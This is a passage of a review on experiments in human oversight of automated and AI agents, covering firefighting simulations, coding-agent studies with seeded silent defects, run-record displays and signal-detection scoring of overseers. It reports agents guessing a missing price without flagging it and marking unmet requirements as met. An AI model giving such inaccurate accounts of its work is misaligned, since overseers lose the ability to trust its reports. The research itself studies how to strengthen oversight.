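In the experiments so far, the researchers fixed the division of work or let the operator choose it. An agent can also choose which decisions to make itself. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, studied such agents in simulated firefighting. They recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts. The participants worked with two robots, Brutus and Titus, to rescue victims from a burning building with 14 offices. The robots differed in how many difficult decisions they kept for themselves.

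Both agents scored how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from zero to six. One kept every decision with a score up to 3.5, while the more autonomous one kept everything up to 5. The participant could take a decision back from the agent or hand one over to it. To calculate the scores, the researchers consulted the Rotterdam fire brigade, asked 54 people to rate example situations, and fitted equations to their ratings. When the building is too hot and a victim is far from the source of the fire, the score for sending in a firefighter is:

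M = 6.47 − 0.05·R

R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. With 40 minutes left, M is 4.47, so the less autonomous agent leaves the decision to the participant and the more autonomous one makes it alone. People in the survey became uncomfortable with an agent deciding once the score reached about 4.2. By that standard, the participant should take the decision away from the more autonomous agent.

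Participants took over only 27 percent of the decisions that the more autonomous agent kept despite a score of at least 4.2, though this varied widely between people. Many may not have realised how many decisions the agent was keeping. The less autonomous agent left 71 percent of decisions to the participant and the more autonomous one only 19 percent, yet barely half of the participants noticed any difference between them. Participants reported more moral trust in the less autonomous agent and overrode it less often.

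Verhagen and colleagues also varied what the agent explained. Some participants saw the possible consequences of each option, some saw which features had raised or lowered the score, and others saw neither. Those who saw consequences took over more decisions. The type of explanation was only weakly linked to people's behaviour overall, but with the more autonomous agent, the difference between the groups grew as decisions became more sensitive.

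It is harder to say whether taking over was good. The benchmark of 4.2 describes how comfortable people felt, and the researchers acknowledge that no absolute standard exists for when a person should decide. Most participants rescued every victim, and the agent's autonomy had no significant effect on the share rescued. The experiment shows that people often left sensitive decisions to the agent, but it does not show that this harmed anyone in the building. Testing for such harm would require the agent to make some decisions that were wrong by a standard independent of who made them.

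### Several agents and a late result

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) uses a naval game to examine what people change after a bad result that two AI advisers contributed to. The player divides five aircraft between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser recommends how many aircraft should defend and the other recommends how many should attack. The player then has 30 seconds to decide, and sees the final score at the end of the game. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

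The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they waited and then launched defending aircraft gradually, whereas the defence adviser favoured sending several immediately. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. They switched less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that people blamed the wrong decisions and, to some extent, the wrong adviser.

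The researchers consider another reason a player might have changed the attack. The two tasks shared five aircraft, so a player who thought the defence was too weak could hold attackers in reserve. The researchers asked players about the advisers' mistakes but did not analyse the answers, so blame is an inference from what players changed. The "best" strategy is the one that scored highest in these games, not a proven optimum.

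The design also makes it hard to judge the effect of a poor adviser. The advisers were always well trained in games of medium and high difficulty and poorly trained in easy games, so the quality of the advice changed with the difficulty. And once a player ignored a recommendation, the game moved into a different state and the advisers recommended something else, so players who seemed to respond differently to the same bad advice had not always received the same advice.

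In a microworld, the experimenter can at least measure how much damage each mistake caused by replaying the run with that mistake corrected. But the separate amounts may not add up to the total damage. Suppose a scouting agent overlooks a fire, a dispatching agent sends a truck too late, and ten houses burn. Correcting only the scout's mistake would save eight houses, and correcting only the dispatcher's would save seven. The sum is 15, more than the number of houses that burned, because either correction prevents much of the same damage. An experimenter who wants to score whether overseers blame the right agent should either make one agent clearly responsible or accept either answer.

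### What counts as a failure

Researchers had to decide what counts as an automation failure in all these designs. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have been too careless about this. Experiments have often treated a failure as a sudden, unexplained loss of a function. Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation safety events to argue that this definition is too narrow for real work. They also reject definitions so broad that they limit what a model of human performance can explain. The choice of definition bears on whether a meta-analysis of the degree of automation (how much of a task a machine does instead of a person) can predict how professionals behave.

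The crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam in 2009 illustrates the problem. A faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground when it was about 600 metres up. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it was designed to do just before touchdown, and the crew noticed the loss of speed too late. In a typical laboratory version, the throttle would have stopped working instead of responding as designed to a false reading.

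Skraaning and Jamieson sorted failures into four groups. The table describes them in simplified form and adds an example of each from a forest fire with an agent in command.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example in the simulated fire |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation loses a function or its output deteriorates | The agent stops sending orders |
| Systemic failure | The automation works as designed, but with bad data or in conditions it was not built for | The agent positions trucks using an old wind report |
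| Interaction breakdown | The automation does something that the operator cannot see or understand | The agent switches from protecting houses to saving forest, and the screen does not show it |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | People set up, use or understand the automation wrongly | The overseer believes that the agent checks water levels, but it does not |

The journal published 15 replies, and several commentators wanted to look beyond the machine. In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke places failures in a system of many people and many machines. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points out that the concept of automation failure has limits as the system's boundaries expand, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman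 and colleagues (2024) propose a complementary classification based on an established distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Other commentators objected that the categories overlap and do not separate causes from effects.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) disagrees about where researchers should focus. It argues that human factors specialists should mainly specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it has failed and when it is working as designed in a situation that turns out to be unsafe. On this view, the important question about Flight 1951 is why the crew did not see what the throttle was doing or why it was doing it.

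The two positions lead to different experiments, but a microworld can combine them. One group of overseers could face an agent that stops sending orders, and another group could face an agent that uses an old wind report. Half of each group would have a screen that shows the age of the report. If the screen helped only the overseers whose agent used the old report, both positions would be partly right, because the kind of failure would determine which interface was useful.

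Kanaan and Donmez replied with evidence for and against the original complaint, drawn from a review of driving studies. In most of the studies they classified, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode, which is more than a sudden loss of function. But many used similar situations in which the driver had to take over, and only two studied systemic failures. None of the 15 replies defended the usual scripted failures as representative of real ones.

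The case for more varied failures is convincing as a criticism of what experiments have left out, but less conclusive about what including it would change. The four groups of failures come from accidents and experience of operating complex systems, not from experiments showing that people respond differently to each. If the definition of failure is so broad that every bad outcome counts as a failure of the automation, a researcher can no longer say what the overseer should have noticed.

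### Writing failures for an AI agent

AI agents make the problem harder because their mistakes can look like competent work. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see when it moves out of range, but an order to send two trucks north may be excellent or disastrous depending on the wind, the other trucks and what the agent plans to do next. An overseer can therefore examine a bad order closely and still approve it.

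People seem to miss many mild errors even in simple automation. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three cockpit tasks at a time and had the program occasionally drift or react late without breaking down. Afterwards, people reported 50 percent of these deviations in steering, 40 percent in gauge monitoring and 25 percent in fuel management. With only six people per task, the ranking is uncertain. People may also have noticed some deviations but forgotten them by the time the researchers asked. Still, they reported the smallest share in fuel management, which is the most complex task and the one most like managing a microworld.

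How many different failures an experiment needs depends partly on how varied the agent's errors can be. A seeded failure is an error that researchers place in the agent's behaviour to see whether the overseer catches it. If 60 people all see the agent use the same outdated wind report and 40 of them notice, the researchers have a fairly good estimate of how often people catch that error. They have learned little about whether people would notice an agent that had misunderstood its goal. Dividing several errors among the 60 participants would make each estimate less precise but show how much the results depend on the error.

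It also matters whether overseers can learn when to expect failures. Parasuraman and colleagues scheduled malfunctions at unpredictable moments. In real work, failures often depend on the situation, and experienced people learn to look more closely when the automation is likely to have difficulty. If an agent fails mainly when the wind turns, a good overseer will relax while the wind is steady and concentrate when it changes. Random failures make that skill useless, so an experiment that uses them may underestimate how well people can oversee an agent. To measure the effect, researchers could keep the number of failures the same but make them random for one group and dependent on the wind for another.

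When tasks have many steps, an agent's base rate of errors depends on whether researchers measure it per step or per task. If an agent gets each step right with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, about 18 percent of 20-step tasks will contain at least one error, as will about 63 percent of 100-step tasks. Researchers need to report which rate they mean, because the same agent can seem very reliable to an overseer who approves each step and usually wrong to one who checks only finished tasks.

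An error that lasts several steps may be little easier to catch than a brief one, because the overseer's chances of noticing it are rarely independent. If each of five steps offered an independent 20 percent chance, the overseer would catch the error 67 percent of the time. But an overseer who has accepted the agent's mistaken estimate of the wind will find its next four orders sensible too, so the overall chance may remain close to 20 percent.

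The experimenter also has to say when a long error begins. Suppose the agent reads an old wind report in minute two, sends the trucks north in minute three and leaves the village unprotected until it burns in minute nine. The mistake began in minute two, but the overseer could not have known until the screen showed either the report's age or the trucks' destination. If a truck needs three minutes to return, minute six is the last chance to save the village. An overseer who steps in at minute seven has noticed the error, but too late to prevent the damage. If researchers record these times in advance, they can distinguish an error that nobody could have seen from one that the overseer missed.

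A fixed script can fail as soon as the participant intervenes. If the agent is scripted to send both trucks north in minute three, but the participant has already blocked an earlier order and moved one truck, the planned mistake may be harmless or impossible. One alternative is to tie the error to an event, for example by having the agent ignore the next change of wind whenever it comes. All participants then face the same kind of mistake, though not in exactly the same situation.

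Researchers could also use a real agent and let it make its own mistakes, as some experiments with coding agents do. The errors are then more natural, but participants see different ones, and someone has to identify them afterwards. A compromise would be to record a run in which a real agent went wrong and replay it to every participant. When a participant first intervened, the live agent would take over and respond to the intervention. Participants would all face the same real error until they intervened, and researchers could still see how each person dealt with the agent afterwards.

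## Experiments with language-model agents

Most current AI agents run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write instructions for other software. These agents are harder to study than rule-based automation because the same model may do the same task differently each time. To study oversight, researchers have scripted the agent's behaviour, replayed recordings of real agents, and let live models work in front of participants. They have mostly used programming, web searches and office tasks, which only partly resemble microworlds.

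### Scripted, recorded and live agents

A scripted agent does what the researchers wrote for it, so they know exactly what is wrong with its work and can give every participant the same error. However, they have to guess how real agents fail.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 22 people recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. The web pages contained "dark patterns", designs that manipulate people into buying more or giving away personal data. The recordings contained mistakes that a real agent had made, and they kept the agent's behaviour constant and spared participants from waiting for it. Participants could pause or skip the video to show that they would have stepped in, but the agent could not respond.

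In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent than when they worked alone. They often avoided it by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without having identified the manipulation. Stopping a recording takes little effort, but in real use they would still have to do the shopping themselves. Supervising also narrowed their attention, and several people looked only at the product the agent had chosen.

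Researchers can make a recording respond to users in a limited way by preparing branches for it. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), Yang, Pu and colleagues used a branching recording to test TaskVM, a screen that shows what the user wants changed, what must stay the same and what the applications currently contain. Each of the 37 participants used both TaskVM and an ordinary chat window. The replay fixed the agent's steps and the timing of its errors. When participants did something the script did not cover, an operator steered them back to it.

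People felt more able to correct the agent with TaskVM, rating their control at 5.56 out of 7, against 4.63 with the chat window. But their interventions succeeded equally often, in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. Nobody succeeded with both, although about nine people would have if success with one were unrelated to success with the other. Something else in the design, such as which tasks people did with which interface, may therefore have largely determined who succeeded. The study is better evidence of how much control people felt than of how much they had. Fourteen participants later used a live model on their own tasks, which tested whether they could work with TaskVM when nothing was scripted.

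Live models make mistakes that researchers might not think of. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI. This agent browses the web and lets the user edit its plan or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

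This is a realistic error, but only six people saw it. The researchers also had to check every result by hand and adjust what counted as correct when participants changed their minds about what they wanted. For their other two studies, they switched to records of finished runs.

| | Scripted agent | Recorded run | Live model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all participants see the same events? | Yes, until someone intervenes | Yes, unless the replay has branches | No |
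| Where do the errors come from? | The researchers | A real agent, possibly an outdated one | A real agent |
| Who controls when failures happen? | The researchers | The researchers, by choosing the run | Nobody |
| Can the agent respond to the overseer? | As far as the script allows | No, or only along prepared branches | Yes |

Recordings also become outdated. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in their second study and on GPT-5 in their third. Newer agents may no longer make the same mistakes, so people who can spot the errors in an old recording may still miss a current agent's errors.

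### Silent defects and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) combined a scripted first mistake with an agent that participants could talk to. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom said they checked less after the AI had done well for a while. They then gave six short programming tasks to 36 people who all knew at least basic Python.

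In each task, the participant asked a coding agent to write one function, such as one that adds up the charges on members' accounts. The participant could read and edit the code, run it with any input, or question the agent about it. Before the participant could hand the work over, the code had to pass automatic checks that the participant could not see. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

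The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. In the remaining two it failed visibly, and a comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw how their first-round solutions had done before starting the second. The researchers varied the order between participants.

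The silent defect in the billing task was that the code ignored refunds. If a member paid 50 dollars and got 50 dollars back, the total should have been zero, but the program gave 50. Anyone who tried this case would see the error, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal it.

People fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The share rose from 27.8 percent in the first round to 51.4 percent in the second. The table shows how far people got in each round.

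| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked more than they had to | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

The last row includes two defects that people fixed without going through the earlier stages. Almost everyone did some extra checking in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks and better interpretation of the results. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant.

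People may have improved in the second round because they had more practice, or because they had learned that some of their earlier solutions were wrong. One participant said that learning this "made me think there might be a trap". The experiment had no group without this feedback, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Four of the six tasks also began with faulty code, a far higher failure rate than most people would tolerate in an agent at work. The first-round figure is probably a better guide to how people perform when they are not expecting a hidden error.

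### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the agent's work. The researchers measured it by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do to look for evidence beyond the agent's first answer, such as rereading the requirements or writing a test.
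- Effective oversight is whether they find the seeded defect and fix it.

Someone who reruns the supplied billing example three times and is certain that the code works has plenty of perceived and behavioural oversight but no effective oversight. Such misplaced confidence was common, with people rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79 percent) of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve their judgement of their own work.

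Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. People also spent longer on tasks when they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 when they did not), although some of that time presumably went into the repair. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but neither device's data reliably indicated who would find the defect.

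More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of them, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Differences in skill at repairing code may explain part of the gap. In four cases, people recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it, and the researchers counted these as failures of oversight. At work, such a person could reject the code and ask a colleague for help. These were only four of the 43 cases, but they would matter if most came from the beginners.

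The choice of defect mattered even more than skill. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed the error in a timetable program. That program was meant to merge overlapping classes, but it also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.50 for billing and 4.08 for the timetable. An experiment using only one of these tasks would have suggested that people catch either most silent defects or almost none. The researchers had not seen the difference between the tasks when they piloted them.

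Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure makes people more watchful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 of these defects. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they fixed one of 11. A single success by the agent may have been enough to make people less watchful again.

The 11 cases came from only six people, and two more successes would have raised the figure to 27 percent. The tasks also differed between the two groups, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, people fixed about 40 percent of silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. This comparison is also imperfect, because by the second round everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. An experiment designed for this question would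 give many more people the same silent defect after zero, one or several correct tasks.

### Checking the record of a finished run

Many agents produce a long record of their steps, with explanations and screenshots, so that users can check the work afterwards. After their study with the live agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better record would help people find errors. Participants had to imagine that they had given the agent a question, left, and returned to find an answer.

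The second study compared three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand from real runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. Each kind of summary came with its own questions, which may account for some of the difference. The participants' explanations are perhaps more useful than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

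In the third study, 12 new participants judged eight answers each, four with the agent's ordinary record and four with a new display that linked a specification to that record. Half of the answers were wrong. If the agent mistakenly counted a requirement as met, the new display showed a green tick for it, as a real system relying on the agent's account might.

People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (72.9 percent) with the ordinary record and 37 (77.1 percent) with the new display. The published averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). In Dissanayake and colleagues' terms,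 the display increased perceived oversight without making oversight more effective at catching errors.

With so few participants, a moderate effect on accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed, and the size of the effect on confidence is very uncertain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Still, the study shows that a design can look successful by two common measures, speed and confidence, while people miss almost half of the errors.

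### What the tasks lack as microworlds

Each of these tasks meets one of the three criteria for a microworld because it hides something from the participant, such as a defect, a missing price or the agent's reasons for a choice. The table shows how well they meet the other two.

| Task | Does the situation change while the overseer reads? | Do the overseer's decisions affect what happens next? |
|---|---|---|
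| Programming (Dissanayake and colleagues) | No, the agent waits for a request | Yes, within one short task |
| Finished records (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | No | No |
| Recordings of Operator (Tang and colleagues) | Yes, while the video plays | No |
| Replay with branches (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Partly, along prepared branches |
| Live Magentic-UI (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |

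Only the live study clearly meets all three criteria, and the researchers had the least control over it. It also shows why timing matters. The agent assumed that the family buying aquarium passes did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

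In the programming tasks, by contrast, an overseer could spend ten minutes on a defect and lose only time. If the billing agent instead processed 20 real accounts a minute and one in ten was due a refund, an overseer who let it run for 10.8 minutes while looking for the defect would end up with about 22 wrong balances. One who paused the agent first would avoid these errors but have more than 200 accounts waiting. The overseer would have to decide whether a suspicion was strong enough to justify stopping the work, which nobody had to do in the experiment.

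The agent's mistakes also had no consequences beyond the task in which they occurred. A wrong total in the billing program did not affect the timetable, and apart from the feedback between rounds, participants saw no later results that revealed mistakes they had missed. Experiments with permission prompts, in which people approve or refuse an agent's individual actions, often have the same limitation.

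Static tasks can still be realistic. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them at the same company, who used software agents. The developers gave their agents relatively small tasks, so they did not have to watch the agents work and could review the results more easily. A static task such as checking a short finished function resembles this kind of oversight fairly well. It is less like overseeing an agent that works for hours on a shared project, where other people may build on a mistake before anyone reviews it.

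### Putting agents into a changing world

C.O.R.A. is one attempt to combine language-model agents with a traditional microworld. An AI institute involving Carnegie Mellon University is developing the game with the American Red Cross. The player distributes shelter, food and specialist staff after a disaster. *Development of a Disaster Simulation Research & Training Platform* (Dai and Gottron) describes a map on which floods spread and one infrastructure failure can cause others, so a delayed response has later effects. The program records each change in the situation and each of the player's decisions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games* lists C.O.R.A. alongside older microworlds such as Minimap and the Beer Game.

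AI agents give the player suggestions in a chat window, and researchers can change them to study when people follow them. The developers also plan to give the agents human-like reasoning flaws, such as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. An anchored agent might keep recommending food deliveries to the district that flooded first, even after the water had moved elsewhere. This would be a useful seeded failure because each recommendation could look sensible on its own.

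Dai and Gottron describe the platform and its aims but report no experimental results. The agents they describe mainly give advice, so studying oversight of an agent that acts would require a version in which the agent distributes the supplies itself and the player can watch, stop or correct it.

CREW-Wildfire is a firefighting simulation designed to evaluate how teams of language-model agents work together. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) extends it to 25 missions with up to 50 workers. The program generates each landscape from a number called a seed, and reusing a seed reproduces its landscape. Researchers could therefore give many overseers the same starting conditions, though the agents might then behave differently. However, the missions measure how well the agents perform, so a study of oversight would have to add a person with a screen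 and a way to intervene.

*Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab, a program that takes a user's description of a team and a mission in ordinary language and creates a map, along with a language-model agent for each team member. The user can follow the agents' movements, conversations and reasons, and interview them afterwards, but does not supervise the mission.

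To see how realistic these teams were, the researchers recreated an experiment in which three people rescued 35 victims in the computer game Minecraft. They ran 20 simulations and asked the agents to rate their teams on six qualities, using a questionnaire adapted from the one the human players had answered. The agents gave lower ratings than the human players on all six. The gap was largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust, but the researchers had set trust high in half of the simulated teams and low in the other half. Because the comparison rests on questionnaires, it does not show whether the agents acted like the human players. In a separate test with three runs in each condition, the agents finished about as quickly whether or not they could talk to each other. An overseer who watched their conversations for signs of trouble might therefore learn little about how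 the mission was going.

Speed is a practical obstacle to combining the two kinds of research. A language model may take several seconds or more to choose an action, while the fire in WINFIRE spreads every six seconds. If the fire keeps spreading while the agent chooses, the agent may perform badly only because it is slow. If the simulation pauses for the agent, as it does in VirT-Lab, the overseer may get extra time to read and no longer face the time pressure that the microworld was meant to provide. Researchers could slow the fire down for everyone or let the agent plan several moves ahead. If the agent planned ahead, the overseer would see slightly outdated orders, which is a realistic problem.

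Evidence so far is discouraging for replacing human overseers with cheaper simulated people. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested ten language models as participants in reconstructed human experiments and found limited and inconsistent agreement with the original results. The models' answers tended to cluster at two extremes where people's did not, and larger models were not reliably better. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) compared models with people in tasks where the situation responds to each decision, and also found fundamental limitations in using models as substitutes. Simulated participants could still help researchers find confusing instructions or broken software before recruiting anyone. They would be a poor basis for estimating how often people miss an agent's mistakes, because that rate depends on lapses and differences between people that the models reproduce badly.

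## Measuring whether the human was in control

Suppose an agent commands the fire crews in a simulated forest and saves the village in nine runs out of ten without any help. An overseer who never looks at the screen will get the same result. An attentive overseer who catches three-quarters of the agent's failures in time will save the village in 97.5 percent of runs. If a researcher starts by thinking that an overseer is equally likely to be attentive or inattentive, one saved village should raise the probability that the overseer is attentive only from 50 to 52 percent. Ten saved villages in a row should raise it only to 69 percent, because the agent usually succeeds without help. One caught failure is much stronger evidence, since an inattentive overseer would have caught nothing.

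A good outcome therefore does not prove that the overseer was in control. Besides scoring the state of the system over time, researchers can score whether the overseer detected failures, how good and timely the interventions were, and how well the overseer understood the situation. An overseer may do well on one of these measures and badly on another, for example by spotting a bad order but replacing it with a worse one.

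### The state of the system

A simple way to score a run is to add up how far the system was from its goal at each step:

D = Σ |y(t) − g(t)|

Here y(t) is the state at time t and g(t) is the goal. The bars mean that a surplus and a shortage of the same size count equally. If several quantities matter, the researcher weights each one and adds the results. The weights are value judgements, since a fire commander's score depends on how many squares of forest the researcher considers equal to one house.

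Scores that use only the final state depend too much on when the run ends. In the earlier warehouse example, the overseer with three-day-old reports was 12.5 cases from the target on day 9, while the one with two-day-old reports was 50 cases away. Scoring only the final state would rank the first overseer higher, even though the first overseer's swings were growing and the second's were dying out. The accumulated deviations from day 0 to day 9 are about 713 cases for the first overseer and 488 for the second, so this measure correctly ranks the second higher.

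Two reasonable scores for the same runs can also be almost unrelated. In *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) asked 158 employees of various companies to run the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory, for 12 simulated months and make it as valuable as possible. One score was the total change in the company's value. The other, the trend score, was the number of months in which the value rose, excluding the first month. The correlation between them was only 0.13.

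A participant who invests heavily may lose money for months and then gain a great deal, which produces a high total and a low trend score. A few extreme results can also dominate the total. When Danner and colleagues trimmed the extreme results of seven people, the total's correlation with performance in another dynamic task rose from 0.03 to 0.24. The trend score avoids this problem because it ignores the size of each gain or loss. But ignoring size would be a serious defect in a study of oversight, where an agent might do well for eleven months and ruin the company in the twelfth. Researchers should choose the score before they see the data, so that they can't pick whichever one favours their new screen.

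### Hits, false alarms and the overseer's threshold

Signal detection theory offers a way to score detection separately from outcomes. Researchers developed it to describe how people pick out signals from noise, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to overseers who look for signs of risky or faulty behaviour. In the simplest case, every action by the agent is either harmful or safe, and the overseer either blocks it or lets it through. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the overseer blocks. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe actions that the overseer blocks. Two further measures combine these rates:

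d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the overseer can tell harmful actions from safe ones. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence the overseer wants before blocking an action. An overseer with a positive c is reluctant to block, while one with a negative c blocks readily.

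Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. An overseer catches 15 of the harmful actions and also blocks 49 of the 980 safe ones. H is 0.75 and F is 0.05, so d′ is about 2.3 and c is about 0.5. This overseer is fairly good at telling harmful actions from safe ones but somewhat reluctant to block.

The percentage of correct decisions would be misleading here. The overseer judges 946 of the 1,000 actions correctly, but someone who approved everything without looking would judge 980 correctly. The hit rate alone would also be misleading, because anyone can get a perfect score by blocking everything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, therefore measure both how often people catch the AI's errors and how often they leave correct work alone.

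Separating d′ from c also shows what a new screen has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, considers whether a longer account of an agent's work might make errors harder for them to recognise, lowering d′, or make them more suspicious, lowering c. Designers would need different remedies for these effects, but a simple accuracy score can't distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system that recommends an answer can change how much evidence people require to reach a judgement, even when their overall performance stays the same.

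These measures are imprecise when failures are rare. If an overseer catches 15 of 20 harmful actions, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 53 to 89 percent. Even if the researcher knew the false-alarm rate exactly, d′ could range from 1.7 to 2.9.

A hit rate of 0 or 100 percent is also a problem because z is then infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of harmful and safe actions. This works less well when safe actions greatly outnumber harmful ones. For example, an overseer who blocks all 1,000 actions treats harmful and safe ones alike, so d′ should be 0, but the correction gives about −1.3. Researchers should also report the raw counts and, if possible, estimate d′ from several runs.

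What to count can also be unclear. An overseer who watches trucks move on a map doesn't make a separate decision about each order, so the number of safe actions let through depends on how finely the researcher divides the run. Reporting false alarms per hour avoids this problem, but researchers can't calculate d′ from that rate. Five bad orders that stem from one outdated wind report should count as a single failure.

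### What the oversight was worth

Detection scores don't reflect how much loss each mistake causes. Suppose that in the same example a harmful action causes a loss of 100 and a wrongly blocked safe action causes a loss of 2. Without an overseer, the agent causes a loss of 20 × 100 = 2,000. The overseer who catches 15 harmful actions lets five through, for a loss of 500, and blocks 49 safe ones, for a loss of 98, so the total loss is 598.

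The net benefit of oversight is the loss the agent would cause alone minus the loss with the overseer present:

net benefit = L(alone) − L(with overseer)

This overseer's net benefit is 2,000 − 598 = 1,402. Someone who blocks everything catches all 20 harmful actions but loses 1,960 on the safe ones, leaving a net benefit of 40.

| Overseer | Harmful actions caught | Safe actions blocked | d′ | Total loss | Net benefit |
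|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or someone who approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| The overseer in the example | 15 | 49 | 2.3 | 598 | 1,402 |
| Someone equally perceptive but readier to block | 17.5 | 121 | 2.3 | about 490 | about 1,510 |
| Someone who blocks everything | 20 | 980 | 0 | 1,960 | 40 |

The third row shows the average result that signal detection theory predicts for the best criterion at these costs. The overseer in the example could reduce the loss by almost a fifth by blocking more readily, without becoming any better at recognising harm, and d′ alone would not show this.

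Net benefit also depends on the agent. Suppose a better agent takes only one harmful action in 1,000, and the overseer in the example keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates. The agent alone would cause a loss of 100. With the overseer, the average loss would be about 125, because wrongly blocking actions would lose more than preventing harm would save. An overseer who performs just as well as before can therefore become a net burden when the agent improves. The result also depends on the losses assigned to harmful actions and wrongly blocked ones, and a company would have to count the overseer's time as well.

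One way to include human effort is to set how reliable the final results must be and measure how much human review that takes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

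### A run without the overseer

In the example, a researcher can calculate the loss that would have occurred without oversight by counting the harmful actions. This doesn't work when actions affect each other. If an overseer blocks an order to send a truck north, the agent may try again, choose something worse or make no further mistakes. A record of the supervised run shows only what happened after the block, so the researcher also needs to run the same agent from the same starting point without the overseer.

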